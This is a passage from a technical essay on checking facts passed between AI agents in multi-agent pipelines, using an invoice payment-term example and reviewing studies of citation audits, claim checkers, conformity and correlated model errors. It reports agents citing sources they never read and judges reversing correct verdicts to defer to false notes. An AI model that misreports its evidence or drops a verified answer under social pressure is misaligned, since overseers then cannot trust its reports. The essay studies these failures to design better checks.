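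But 30 is just as well formed as 45, so if the research agent creates an object with the wrong term, the receiver gets an exact copy of the error. In one demonstration by Ran and colleagues, several agents share an environment, and a change one agent makes to the weather immediately reaches all the others, which amounts to shared agent memory with better data types. Handing over a live connection to the register seems more promising for grounding, because the receiver could use it to run its own query. The paper's numerical results concern agents that use tools, and its only evidence for the multi-agent use comes from case studies.

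### Why a citation is not enough

A citation helps the receiver find the source but can't replace reading it, because the sender may never have opened the source, or the source may not contain the claim.

*The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes both problems in Alicia, a personal agent that answers from an archive of notes. Alicia once claimed that courage requires feeling the body's fear signal rather than suppressing it, and cited a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. It had retrieved one of its own earlier summaries, which made the claim and credited the note, but not the note itself. The note contained details of the book and a general remark about feeling and self-knowledge, but nothing about courage.

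A reviewer then examined 33 citations from Alicia's test runs. In 20 cases, Alicia had reached the cited source only through an intermediary document. The reviewer could inspect 15 of those sources and found that two fully supported the claim, seven partly supported it and six did not support it at all. Alicia had retrieved another 12 sources directly, and of these, six fully supported the claim, one partly supported it and five did not support it at all. The remaining citation was unclear. Opening the source seems to have helped, but it did not guarantee that the source supported the claim.

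These numbers are too small to estimate how often other systems fail this way. They come from one agent and three prompts, and a single reviewer judged excerpts rather than complete sources. The data are private, and nobody has resolved the doubtful cases. The audit also did not involve handoffs between agents. Still, a payments agent that copies "source: C-204" from the research agent's message creates the same kind of citation, and a later agent could easily mistake it for evidence that two agents had read the contract.

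Citation counts can reward the wrong behaviour. One of Alicia's answers credited the intermediate summary in its prose, but the audit counted only bracketed citations and so recorded none.

Citing the right source doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *ProvenAI* (2026), Faizan and Alharthi gave a small language model 7,405 questions that required it to combine facts from different documents. Its citations scored 71.55% against the known supporting documents, but only 53.53% of its answers were correct. Strict grading of the answers' wording probably explains some of the gap. In one example, they removed the retrieved documents one at a time. Removing one cited document had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents noticeably changed the output.

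*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes evidence that influences a conclusion from evidence that supports it. The survey calls a connection a "candidate" link if the record shows only that content may have passed from a document into a claim. A log entry showing that the research agent opened C-204 would be a candidate link. It becomes support only after the claim is checked against the contents of C-204.

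### Comparing the claim with the record

For the payment term, the comparison is simple. Both values are in days, 30 does not equal 45, and no language model needs to judge. Other numbers need some allowance for units and rounding. Solatorio defines four rules, where *v̂* is the reported value converted to the record's unit and *v*\* is the stored value:

- An exact match requires *v̂* = *v*\*.
- A rounded match requires the two values to be equal after rounding to a set number of decimal places.
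- An alias match requires *v̂* × *s* = *v*\* for some approved scale *s*, such as 1,000 when the message gives a figure in thousands.
- A tolerance match requires |*v̂* − *v*\*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*v*\*|), where δ is an absolute allowance and ρ a relative one. The message must also include a word such as "about".

A looser rule accepts everything a stricter one does, and usually more, so the choice of rule can determine whether a claim passes. For example, the paper first presents 6% as an erroneous report of the Philippines' 5.7% economic growth, but later accepts 6 for the same record under a rule that rounds to whole numbers.

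The right tolerance also depends on the field. The 2% allowance in *The Hallucination Snowball* would permit less than a day's difference on a 45-day term, but a difference of $100,000 on a $5 million balance.

Automatic number rules can reject many correct claims in ordinary prose, where the same quantity can be written in different ways. In Hobbs and Hinson's benchmark test, one such rule rejected 107 of 22,832 supported claims (about 0.47%) and 29 of 6,488 unsupported ones (about 0.45%), so overall it was no more likely to reject an unsupported claim than a supported one. Hobbs and Hinson point out that the rule's effect on their score cannot be determined from these totals, because the score averages separate results from 11 datasets.

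If the stored fact is a sentence rather than a field, the system needs an *entailment test*, in which a judge, usually a model, decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that a designer can prompt a general language model with the passage and the claim or use a model built for the task. Either can recognise that "net 45" and "payable within 45 days" mean the same thing, which an exact text comparison would miss.

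Such models can also be sensitive to wording. The five checkers that Godbole and Jia studied tended to reject correct claims that paraphrased the source heavily. They also missed small errors in text that otherwise followed the source closely. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest word overlap with the source. "The payment term is 30 days from the invoice date" differs from the correct sentence by one number, so it is the kind of error these checkers had difficulty catching, but a direct comparison of the two fields would always catch it.

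The checkers in that study are now old, but paraphrase is still a problem. Hobbs and Hinson report that their system kept only 65% of the supported claims in a set of heavily paraphrased news summaries. On a set drawn from Wikipedia, it kept 71%. AI agents, rather than people, reviewed a sample of its errors on the Wikipedia set and found that it had rejected some fair paraphrases, and some other claims over trivial missing details.

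### How accurate the checkers are

Most recent accuracy figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a given document. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. The table includes a general model's result from *HalluGuard* (2025) and two results from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), which compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheaper model that returns a decision and a probability but no text.

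| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, general model | 76.2% | Godbole and Jia, January 2025 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, specialised checker | 77.4% | Godbole and Jia, January 2025 |
| Qwen3-32B, general model | 77.6% | *HalluGuard*, October 2025 |
| Jev 1.13.0, decision model, on 495 claims | 73.3% | Do Rosario and Atef, October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, general model, on the same 495 claims | 73.8% | Do Rosario and Atef, October 2026 |
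| Nimble-v4-max, decision model | 79.5% | Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026 |
| GauntletScore, three models combined | 79.5% | Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026 |

The best scores have risen by only about two points in nearly two years, even though general models have improved much more. The lower figures for the 495 claims don't show that GPT-6 Astra is worse than GPT-4-turbo, because the sample is small and Jev itself scores 78.7% on the public leaderboard. Astra was also told not to write out its reasoning, and in the main test it mostly did no reasoning. Both 2026 papers come from companies that sell AI products, and Hobbs and Hinson sell the system they tested.

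The datasets may account for part of the ceiling on scores. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, every leading system on the leaderboard scores around 60%. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) lists 84.4 for o3-mini, an older model, on a set with the same name. This suggests that the selection of examples or the scoring method can affect the score more than the choice of checker does.

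Checkers with similar average scores can also make different errors. In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, Jev and Astra had statistically indistinguishable scores, but Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. This difference matters more than the average in a pipeline, because an approved error becomes a premise for later steps.

The effect of these two rates also depends on how common errors are. GauntletScore caught 77.2% of unsupported claims on average, close to the three quarters assumed in the earlier calculation for a five-agent pipeline, but it accepted only 81.9% of supported ones. Suppose it had the same rates on 1,000 claims, of which 50 were wrong. It would catch about 39 of the wrong claims and reject about 172 correct ones, so more than four in five of the claims it rejected would be correct. The earlier calculation ignored these false rejections. They are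 a good reason to keep important facts in fields that software can compare exactly, and to use models only where the store contains prose.

### Labels and what to do with them

The benchmark has only two labels. Do Rosario and Atef note that a true claim counts as unsupported if it is missing from the document. That is a sensible way to grade a checker, but an agent in a pipeline could easily read "unsupported" as "false".

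The ambiguity gets worse when a check isn't completed. GauntletScore refused to check seven claims, and Hobbs and Hinson scored them as unsupported. If a pipeline followed the same rule, a network fault during the look-up would look like evidence against the research agent. The pipeline needs to respond differently when the register contradicts a claim, when the register lacks the fact, and when the query never ran.

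Even if the record supports the claim, the payments agent should calculate with the stored value, because the message might have rounded it or left out its unit.

If the record *contradicts* the claim, as it does here, the payments agent uses the stored value. It also sends the claim back to the research agent with the record number, because the research agent may have used 30 days elsewhere, perhaps in a cash-flow forecast that the payments agent never sees.

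If the agent has *not found* the fact, it should first check that the query worked. A second search by customer number may succeed where a misspelt name failed. If the fact really is absent, the agent can stop or pass the claim on marked as unverified. Anything derived from that claim needs the same mark, as in "ten days late, payment term unverified". Claims that will never have a record need different treatment.

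Independent grounding has an advantage when the comparison wrongly rejects a true claim. Suppose the research agent had correctly reported "a month and a half" and a strict rule failed to match this with 45 days. Software that blocks mismatched messages would stop the work. A payments agent that has itself retrieved the term already has the 45-day figure and can continue, though it would send the research agent an unnecessary query.

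### Checks written before the work begins

The procedure so far starts when a message arrives. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, VERIMAP, that sets the checks in advance. One language model plans the task, divides it among other agents and writes tests for each agent's output. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are plain-language instructions for a model that judges the output. Agents pass results as named variables in a fixed format, so each receiver can identify each value.

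An output has to pass every test. If it fails one, the agent gets an explanation or an error message and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan. For the Norvale invoice, the planner might require a whole number of days, a record for the right customer and a value equal to the one in the register. The research agent's answer of 30 days, taken from an old Norvale contract, would pass the first two tests. It would fail the third, the only one that compares the value with the register.

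Xu and colleagues compared VERIMAP with a team that had no checks and with one whose general verifier judged each result against the agent's instructions. In the main runs, GPT-4.1 planned the work and GPT-4o-mini did it.

| Task | No checks | General verifier | Checks written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several news articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Difficult programming problems | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
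| Mathematics olympiad problems | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Checks written in advance helped most with code and mathematics, where a program can test the result. The news questions are closer to looking up facts, and on those the gain over the general verifier was negligible. With other planners, VERIMAP did worse than the general verifier, scoring 55.8% against 65.8% with o3 and 64.6% against 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone scored 84.4%, better than any of the teams.

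The type of check probably explains much of this. The planner wrote about seven plain-language checks per news question, but only one Python check for every four questions. With GPT-4.1 as planner, VERIMAP got 21.8% of the news questions wrong. Xu and colleagues report a 21.2% rate of wrong results that passed verification, so if both figures are shares of all questions, nearly every remaining error had passed the checks. This is partly inevitable because the system retries anything that fails, but passing still gave little assurance about the answers that were wrong.

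The general verifier is the more interesting comparison for independent grounding because it had the same tools as the agent it was checking. These included the search tool for the news articles, so it could look for the evidence again. Adding it raised accuracy on the news questions from 67.0% to 77.6%, or to 73.2% when the system could not write a new plan. However, the verifier could judge a result without searching, and some of the gain may come from giving the agents another attempt.

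## What makes the second look independent

A checker with the same tools as the agent it checks can still repeat that agent's mistake. Suppose the payments agent reads "30 days" in the research agent's message and then searches the register for a 30-day term. It may find one in an expired Norvale contract and stop searching. Hiding the message until the payments agent has finished its search would prevent this, but it would not help if a shared search index returned the expired contract to both agents, as in the earlier example.

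A designer therefore has to establish whether the first agent's claim influences the checker, and whether the two agents' looks at the source can fail for the same reason. Experiments on these questions mostly test judges that inspect another agent's work, agents that answer quiz questions, or models that assess a passage they are given.

### How a reported answer affects the check

A reported answer can influence the payments agent before it reads any records. If it searches for "Norvale 30-day payment term", an index that ranks records by similarity will favour contracts that mention 30 days. The claim can also affect how the agent reads the right record. Norvale's current contract might set a 45-day payment term and a 30-day notice period, and an agent looking for "30 days" may mistake the notice period for the payment term. Or the agent may read the record correctly and still accept the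 research agent's answer, perhaps because it assumes the research agent knows about an amendment.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a checking protocol for questions about medical images that guards against all of this by limiting the information each stage receives. The first stage receives the competing answers but not the image, and identifies which observation would distinguish them. The second examines the image for that observation without receiving either answer. The third matches the observation to one of the answers, with no indication of which is under review. For the contract, one component would turn the disputed term into a question, another would read the register without receiving the figure "30 days", and a third would compare the result with the candidate values, with no indication of who had reported them.

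### Hiding the draft: Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this separation, in which a model checks its own writing. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the facts in the draft, answers those questions and then revises. The method uses no retrieval and no second agent.

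The variants differ in what the model's context contains while it answers its own questions. In the *joint* variant, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. The *two-step* variant uses a new prompt that contains the questions but not the draft. The *factored* variant gives each question its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers. For biographies, the researchers also tried a factored variant with an extra step that explicitly compares each new answer with the draft.

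| Variant | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | – | – | 71.4 |

The list scores give the share of listed items that were correct, and the biography scores use the FActScore method. Hiding the draft improved every score over the joint variant, but it added only 2.9 points in the biographies, while the explicit comparison added another 7.7. The model has to see both the draft and the new answer to make that comparison, so a checker needs to look for the answer without seeing the draft and then compare the two.

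The form of the question also mattered, but only when the draft answer was hidden. In that case, open questions scored 0.22 on the category lists and yes/no questions scored 0.19. When the model could see the draft, both scored 0.15. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim phrased as a yes/no question, whether or not it was true.

These experiments used Llama 65B, a model from 2023. The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so small differences between variants may be noise. The model could also consult only its own memory. An agent that reads a register has better evidence, which might make it less dependent on the draft.

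### An order that the tools enforce

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation. The system fills in a 133-column table from each publication about a clinical trial in one type of prostate cancer. Several agents read the publication separately and treat it as the authoritative source, so EviSearch is one of the systems closest to independent grounding.

One agent receives the whole publication, including images of its pages. A second sees only the text of the pages it retrieves. A third, the Reconciliation Agent, decides which value goes into the table, but it must first extract every value itself. The system shows it the other agents' values, reasoning and evidence only after this extraction phase. The tools available in each phase enforce the order, so the agent can't see this material early even if it disregards its instructions. The system also withholds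 written advice on where to find values until the extraction is finished, so that the Reconciliation Agent doesn't simply follow the same procedure as the agents it is judging.

A separate verifier's independence is less well protected, because it receives a candidate value along with the cited pages. The only safeguard is an instruction to work out its own answer before comparing the two. The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values in the table, but some of that agreement may come from having seen the value first.

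The full system scored 91.70% accuracy, against 89.01% for a single pass by the same model. However, its best agent, which retrieved its own pages, scored slightly higher by itself, at 92.27%. The evaluation didn't include a version in which the Reconciliation Agent sees the candidates from the start, so the effect of the enforced order is unknown.

The separate readings were more useful for flagging likely errors. Cells in which the first two agents disagreed, or which the verifier could not confirm, made up 15.6% of the table but contained 40% of its errors. A human reviewer who corrected every error in those cells would raise accuracy to 95.22%. Reviewing the same share of cells at random would raise the best single agent's accuracy only to 93.47%.

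A disagreement does not prove an error, though. One version of the system admitted only values the verifier could reproduce, and 53% of the values it dropped under this rule were correct. The verifier could not tell whether it had overlooked a value or the source did not contain it.

### Agents that abandon a correct answer

Experiments on conformity suggest why enforcing the order may be worthwhile. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) asked agents 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for a plausible wrong answer. None of the agents had a store to consult.

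In one arrangement, the other agents had no particular roles. In another, they had a script. One stated the false answer, one invented supporting details, one agreed, one endorsed it as an expert, and one expressed doubt before coming round. The main measure is the share of questions that an agent got right alone and then got wrong after the discussion:

σ = |wrong after discussion ∩ right alone| / |right alone|.

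All 13 models gave up correct answers. Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 15% of the questions when the others had no roles and on 35% when they followed the script. The figures were 27% and 31% for GPT-5, and 67% and 69% for Qwen3-235B. Knowing the subject did little to prevent this. On general knowledge, the models got only 9.4% of questions wrong when answering alone, but gave up 48% of their correct answers when the others had no roles.

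The study also tested whether the false answer survived in an agent's summary of the discussion, which would matter for shared agent memory. Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. GPT-5 got 17.6% of questions wrong alone and reportedly abandoned only 1.7% of its correct answers after the scripted discussion. If the figures cover the same questions, its error rate after the discussion could not have exceeded about 19%, yet it reportedly answered 39.3% wrongly from memory.

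One defence instructed agents to settle on an answer from their own knowledge first, then change it only for a good reason. In the arrangement without roles, this reduced the rate at which GPT-4o abandoned its answers from 46.0% to 17.8%. Instructing agents to examine the other agents' motives and rhetoric reduced it only to 26.5%.

A Llama model trained only to resist other agents abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when those agents supported them. Adding training examples in which the other agents were helpful reduced this to 1.1%. An agent that contradicts everything it hears is not independent, because its answers still depend on what the other agents say. *When Truth Is Distributed* reports a similar limit. Observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on a falsehood but did not lead it to the truth.

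### A peer's claim against a document

An agent with access to the evidence should find it easier to resist another agent's false claim. Liu (2026) tested this in *The Civilization Framework* with Claude Opus 5 and 53 factual questions. Each question came with a near-miss answer attributed to another agent, such as the date a paper was accepted instead of the date the journal received it. The model adopted the false answer in 4.2% of trials when it could search the web, open pages and run code, and in 54.2% when it could only search.

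The difference is large partly because Liu chose questions whose correct answers never appeared on the first page of search results. The search-only agent therefore often had no evidence to contradict the other agent, like a payments agent that can see that record C-204 exists but cannot open it.

Liu also tested whether order mattered in the search-only condition. When the agent had to commit to its own answer before seeing the false one, it still adopted the false one in 31.6% of trials, down from 54.2%. This suggests that an agent easily abandons an answer it has little evidence for, even if it reached that answer first. In this experiment, access to the evidence made more difference than order did.

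The results come from one author, one model and 212 trials per condition. Liu calls them exploratory because the agents exceeded the planned limits on tool use too often, and notes that the prompts in the order comparison differed in length. The results are still unusually relevant to independent grounding because the agent could do its own research after receiving a specific false claim.

Judges can be swayed by someone else's opinion even when they have the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether another agent has completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict without any hint, then repeated the test with a note claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. A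 remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten.

In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows to a new database. The judge counted all 200 both with and without the note, but after reading the note it still marked the task as failed. This was typical of the two Claude models in the study, which investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert in 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals. Their longer investigations also went with more reversals, but this doesn't show that investigating causes deference. Difficult tasks may explain both, since they require more steps and leave more room for doubt.

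A note asserting that a fault was present influenced the judge much more than a note asking it to check for one. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and a note attributed to a domain expert had more effect than one attributed to an earlier language-model judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. If the research agent must send something before the look-up, "please check Norvale's payment term" therefore seems safer than a confident "30 days".

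Brown and colleagues' judges may have been easier to sway than a payments agent would be. They had to decide whether someone had met all the requirements of a task, which leaves room for interpretation, and the note usually appeared in their main instructions. Its effect was about half as large when it appeared in the middle of the transcript. Reversals also seemed less common where the judges could rely on executable tests, as in software repair, and a payment term is more like a test result than an overall assessment. Still, the study found cases of judges deferring after a correct look-up. Hiding a colleague's answer during the search cannot prevent an agent from deferring once it sees that answer. Where both values are numbers, software can compare them so that the agent has no opportunity to defer.

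Two other experiments support making the comparison explicit. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, lead agents had both contradictory claims in every case, but they flagged 72.2% of contradictions when one worker supplied both claims and only 17.1% when the claims came in separate workers' reports. A payments agent also receives its two values separately, one in a message and one from the register, so it might overlook a conflict unless something makes it compare them.

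*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on artificial conflicts between written summaries, figures and the output of external tools. The models were guided more consistently by how recent the evidence was than by explicit information about its reliability. This could be a problem for a register, because the research agent's message is from today and the contract may be two years old. Telling the agent that the register is more reliable may not be enough, so the designers would need to build into the procedure a rule that the register prevails.

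### Two looks that fail together

Now suppose the payments agent never sees the message. Its check can still miss the error for the same reason that another check does. Let *q* be the probability that one check misses a false claim. Two independent checks with the same *q* both miss it with probability *q*². The correlation between their misses, ρ, measures how far they depart from this:

ρ = (P(both miss) − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

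The numerator is the excess of joint misses over what chance would produce. The denominator scales it so that ρ is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always miss together. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

If each check misses 25% of false claims, two independent checks both miss 6.25% of them. If the checks' misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, they both miss about 15.6% (0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.1875). The second check then catches only 37.5% of the false claims that the first missed, instead of 75%.

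A correlation of this size can arise even if the agents never communicate. Suppose that for one false claim in ten, the search index returns an expired contract that agrees with the claim, so every check that uses the index misses the error. For the other nine in ten, each check independently misses the error with probability 1/6. A single check then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25 of the false claims. Two checks both miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/6)² = 0.125, twice as many as independent checks would, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. Adding more checks that use the same index cannot reduce the share of false claims missed below 0.1.

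Agents that work separately can still make the same errors. In EviSearch, more than half of the lost accuracy was in cells that the disagreement warning missed. About 2.8 percentage points were in cells that both extraction agents had left empty, and another 2.0 points were in cells where they agreed on a value and the verifier confirmed it. The agents read the publication in different ways, but they all used the same model and the same parsed text. A few of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference table.

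*A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the KDD Cup 2026, a competition for agents that answer questions from databases, documents and videos. The winning system selected its source tables by voting over five rounds. In five of the 33 tasks that the researchers could check, it left out a table that the reference solution used. In two of those five, the missing table received no votes in any round. Models had also written the reference solutions, so an omission was not necessarily a mistake, but five rounds of agreement did not establish that the sources were complete.

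The runner-up in the same competition extracted tables from documents once and reused them in every attempt at an answer. By default, it aimed for four attempts that agreed. If the extraction had misread a number, all four could have agreed on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues recommend recording where each result came from to distinguish additional computation from additional evidence.

Blind checks make this kind of reuse attractive. *B-CARE* (2026) looks for errors made by programs that classify a text's stance towards a subject. Its checker assesses the evidence without seeing a program's answer, so one assessment can serve several programs. On 5,206 examples, it needed 20.4% fewer assessments than a checker that sees the answer, even when repeated cases were stored and reused. But a wrong assessment affects every program that relies on it, much like a false entry in shared agent memory.

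### What nine judges are worth

The same reasoning applies to a panel. If *n* judges have the same error rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent judges. The panel therefore provides as much information as

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Two judges with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.33, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than 2, because *n*<sub>eff</sub> approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows.

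Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this by having nine models from seven companies each apply the three-way entailment test to 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. No model had to retrieve anything, so the results cover only the comparison step of the look-up.

The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective judges. A calculation that doesn't assume every pair is equally correlated gives 2.16. Both numbers come from the same set of errors, so the panel's accuracy is a more demanding test. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 67.5% for the average one. In a simulation with the same error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

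Unanimous answers were also wrong much more often than they would have been with independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. With independent judges, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous enough that people also disagreed about them, but even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Methods that gave better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

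### Different models with the same mistakes

Choosing models from different companies made little difference to the correlations in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. The least correlated pair had a correlation of 0.161.

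*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern on a larger scale. The study compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 openly available models and usually more possible answers, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

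These percentages describe what happens once both models are wrong, so they are not values of ρ and can't go into the formulas above. They also matter for a handoff. If the research agent misreads the contract as 30 days and the payments agent misreads it as 60, the mismatch reveals a problem. The error looks like confirmation only if both read 30.

More accurate models tended to agree more often on their errors, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for which models came from the same company. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture also agreed more. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The models in both studies are no longer the strongest available, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect that better models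 will make more independent mistakes.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A payments agent that judged "30 days" from its general knowledge of contracts could accept a wrong answer for the same reason.

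Software engineers have also encountered this problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately can still make the same mistakes if they all find the same cases difficult.

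### What another query to the same register secures

When the payments agent queries the register itself, its result no longer depends on how the research agent worded, copied or remembered the payment term. It still depends on the register, and usually on the same index and model that the research agent used. The table shows which dependencies each change to the check would remove.

| Change to the check | Source of error it removes | What the two looks still share |
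|---|---|---|
| Query the register again | Miscopied, misremembered or invented values in the message | Model, index and record |
| Hide the reported value until the query returns | Its influence on the query and the reading | Model, index and record |
| Let software compare the two values | Deference to the colleague after a correct look-up | Index, record and any model that reads it |
| Fetch the record by customer number and date | Errors in how the index ranks similar contracts | Model and record |
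| Use a different model | Some reading errors | Index, record and many of the difficult cases |
| Read the signed contract | Errors made in copying it into the register | Model, and any error in the contract itself |

The correlation formulas can compare some of these. In the example with the expired contract, two checks through the same index both missed 0.125 of the false claims. A third check through the index would reduce this only to about 0.104. If the second check instead fetched the current contract by customer number and date, it would miss with probability 1/6 whether or not the index was at fault. The two checks would then both miss 0.25 × 1/6, or about 0.042, of the false claims. Using a different route to the record can therefore reduce missed claims far more than repeating the same one, though the size of the benefit depends on how often the index is at fault.

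Changing the company that supplies the model helps much less, on Kohli's figures. With *q* = 0.25, replacing an average same-company pair with an average cross-company pair would reduce the rate of joint misses from about 0.144 to 0.135. The least correlated pair would reduce it to about 0.093, so it's better to measure two models' errors on the pipeline's own claims than to rely on their brands. Replacing a second run of the same model could help more, since identical models given identical text tend to repeat themselves. These correlations come from judgments about sentences, and models may rarely make mistakes when they read a number from a named field.

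Access to the record, a blind query and a comparison in software are good places to start, because they need no second model or second source. Access has the strongest experimental support. The evidence for a blind query comes mainly from a single model checking its own drafts, and the case for comparison in software is partly inferred from judges that found the right answer and then deferred. None of the three would catch a typing error in the register, because that requires at least one agent to consult a source that does not take its value from the register.

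## Where to place the checks and what they cost

One query to a register takes almost no time or compute. But if five agents work in sequence and each message contains 40 claims, checking every claim at all four handoffs takes 160 look-ups per task, and for many of these a language model must read and judge a passage. Designers therefore have to choose which claims to check and at which handoffs. The experiments on this choice put the checks in software or in separate models between the agents. None had each receiving agent retrieve the facts from a store itself.

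### An experiment with checks at every handoff

The most direct test of where to place checks is Singh and Pawar's *The Hallucination Snowball*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Four agents, a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer and a Reviewer, worked on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. After the Researcher finished each question, a program altered two or three numbers in its text, for a total of 346 across all questions. The program moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The later agents saw only the altered text.

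Singh and Pawar illustrate the danger with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The Researcher's text gives $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and the Writer blames the increase on supply-chain disruption. The Reviewer, which has no filings to consult, approves the reasoning.

Their first experiment used two instruments to measure how many of the errors in each agent's output were detectable. GPT-4o judged the text without any reference, and a program compared the numbers with reference figures.

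| Text examined | GPT-4o, no reference | Number comparison | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The comparison program's reference included the correct answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's text from before the alteration. No working pipeline has a copy of an agent's output without the mistakes, so the program's results are an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-4o's fall from 72.0% to 50.9% is more realistic, but it may overstate how hard errors are to detect, because a later agent can leave a number out, and then a judge has nothing to flag. It is unclear how the scoring treated such cases.

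The second experiment gave four other models the Researcher's text, where the errors should be easiest to see. The models found between 51.4% and 87.0% of the errors. All four caught errors in percentages more often than errors in dollar amounts, because a large shift in a percentage often looks absurd, while a cost that is 15% too high can look normal. A wrong payment term of 30 days can also look normal.

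The third experiment varied where the checks were placed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash running all the agents. One version had no checks, one had a check after the Reviewer, and one had a check at each of the three handoffs. In the last version, software compared numbers with a 2% tolerance, marked the wrong ones and instructed the next agent to use corrected figures.

| Result | No check | End check | Check at each handoff |
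|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the right value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify".

### An end check that could not correct anything

The end check could detect errors but could not change the report, because no agent came after it. The pipelines with no check and with an end check therefore produced their reports in the same way, and the differences between them in surviving errors and quality are probably variation between runs. So the experiment compares correction with no correction as much as it compares early checks with late ones. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for rewriting.

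This also affects the reported loss of quality. The paper reports a drop of 0.51 points, from the end check's 4.44 to 3.93. Compared with the unchecked pipeline, the drop is 0.23, smaller than the 0.28 difference between the two pipelines that wrote reports in the same way. The rating also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report based on a false number could score well.

Some loss of quality is still plausible. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong number disappeared from the report but the right one did not replace it. Singh and Pawar suggest placing the correct value directly in the next agent's context. Independent grounding would do this automatically, but the experiment didn't test that.

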